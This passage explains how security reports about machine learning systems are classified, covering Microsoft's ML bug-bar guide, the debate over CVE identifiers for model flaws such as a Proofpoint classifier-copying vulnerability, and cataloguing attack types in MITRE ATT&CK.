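Microsoft's guide adapts the first step, deciding what a report is about, to machine learning. Marshall and colleagues list nine threats, with examples, to supplement the company's "bug bar", its standard for sorting security reports. The guide covers only deliberate attacks that would cause a security incident or require a fix. It doesn't assign severity levels, but a separate Microsoft classification for AI systems now does.

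If someone reports that small changes to the wording get malicious emails past a filter, the guide would classify this as an adversarial perturbation. It notes that such an attack makes the model's classifications less reliable but, unlike many software flaws, doesn't necessarily give anyone unauthorised access. Other reports may not call for a change to the model. For example, if people exploit weak access controls to make deepfakes with a face recognition service, the guide treats this as abuse, to be handled by closing accounts.

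Experts disagree about whether CVE identifiers suit machine learning models. Kumar and colleagues list tracking and scoring model vulnerabilities as gaps in current practice, and shared identifiers would help companies warn one another. At least one model vulnerability already has an identifier, CVE-2019-20634, which describes how outsiders could copy the classifier in Proofpoint's email filter by collecting the scores it left in message headers.

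That fault was in a particular product, and the company could stop publishing the scores. Adversarial examples are harder to list because nearly every image classifier has them, an attacker can generate new ones in seconds, and no patch removes them all. It is also unclear whether an identifier should refer to one input, one version of a model or the general weakness, especially when a provider updates its model without telling users. Identifiers therefore make most sense for faults with a definite location, such as a backdoored model file or a privacy library that adds too little noise. General weaknesses seem better suited to Kumar and colleagues' other proposal, that researchers register new kinds of attack in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques that security analysts already use.
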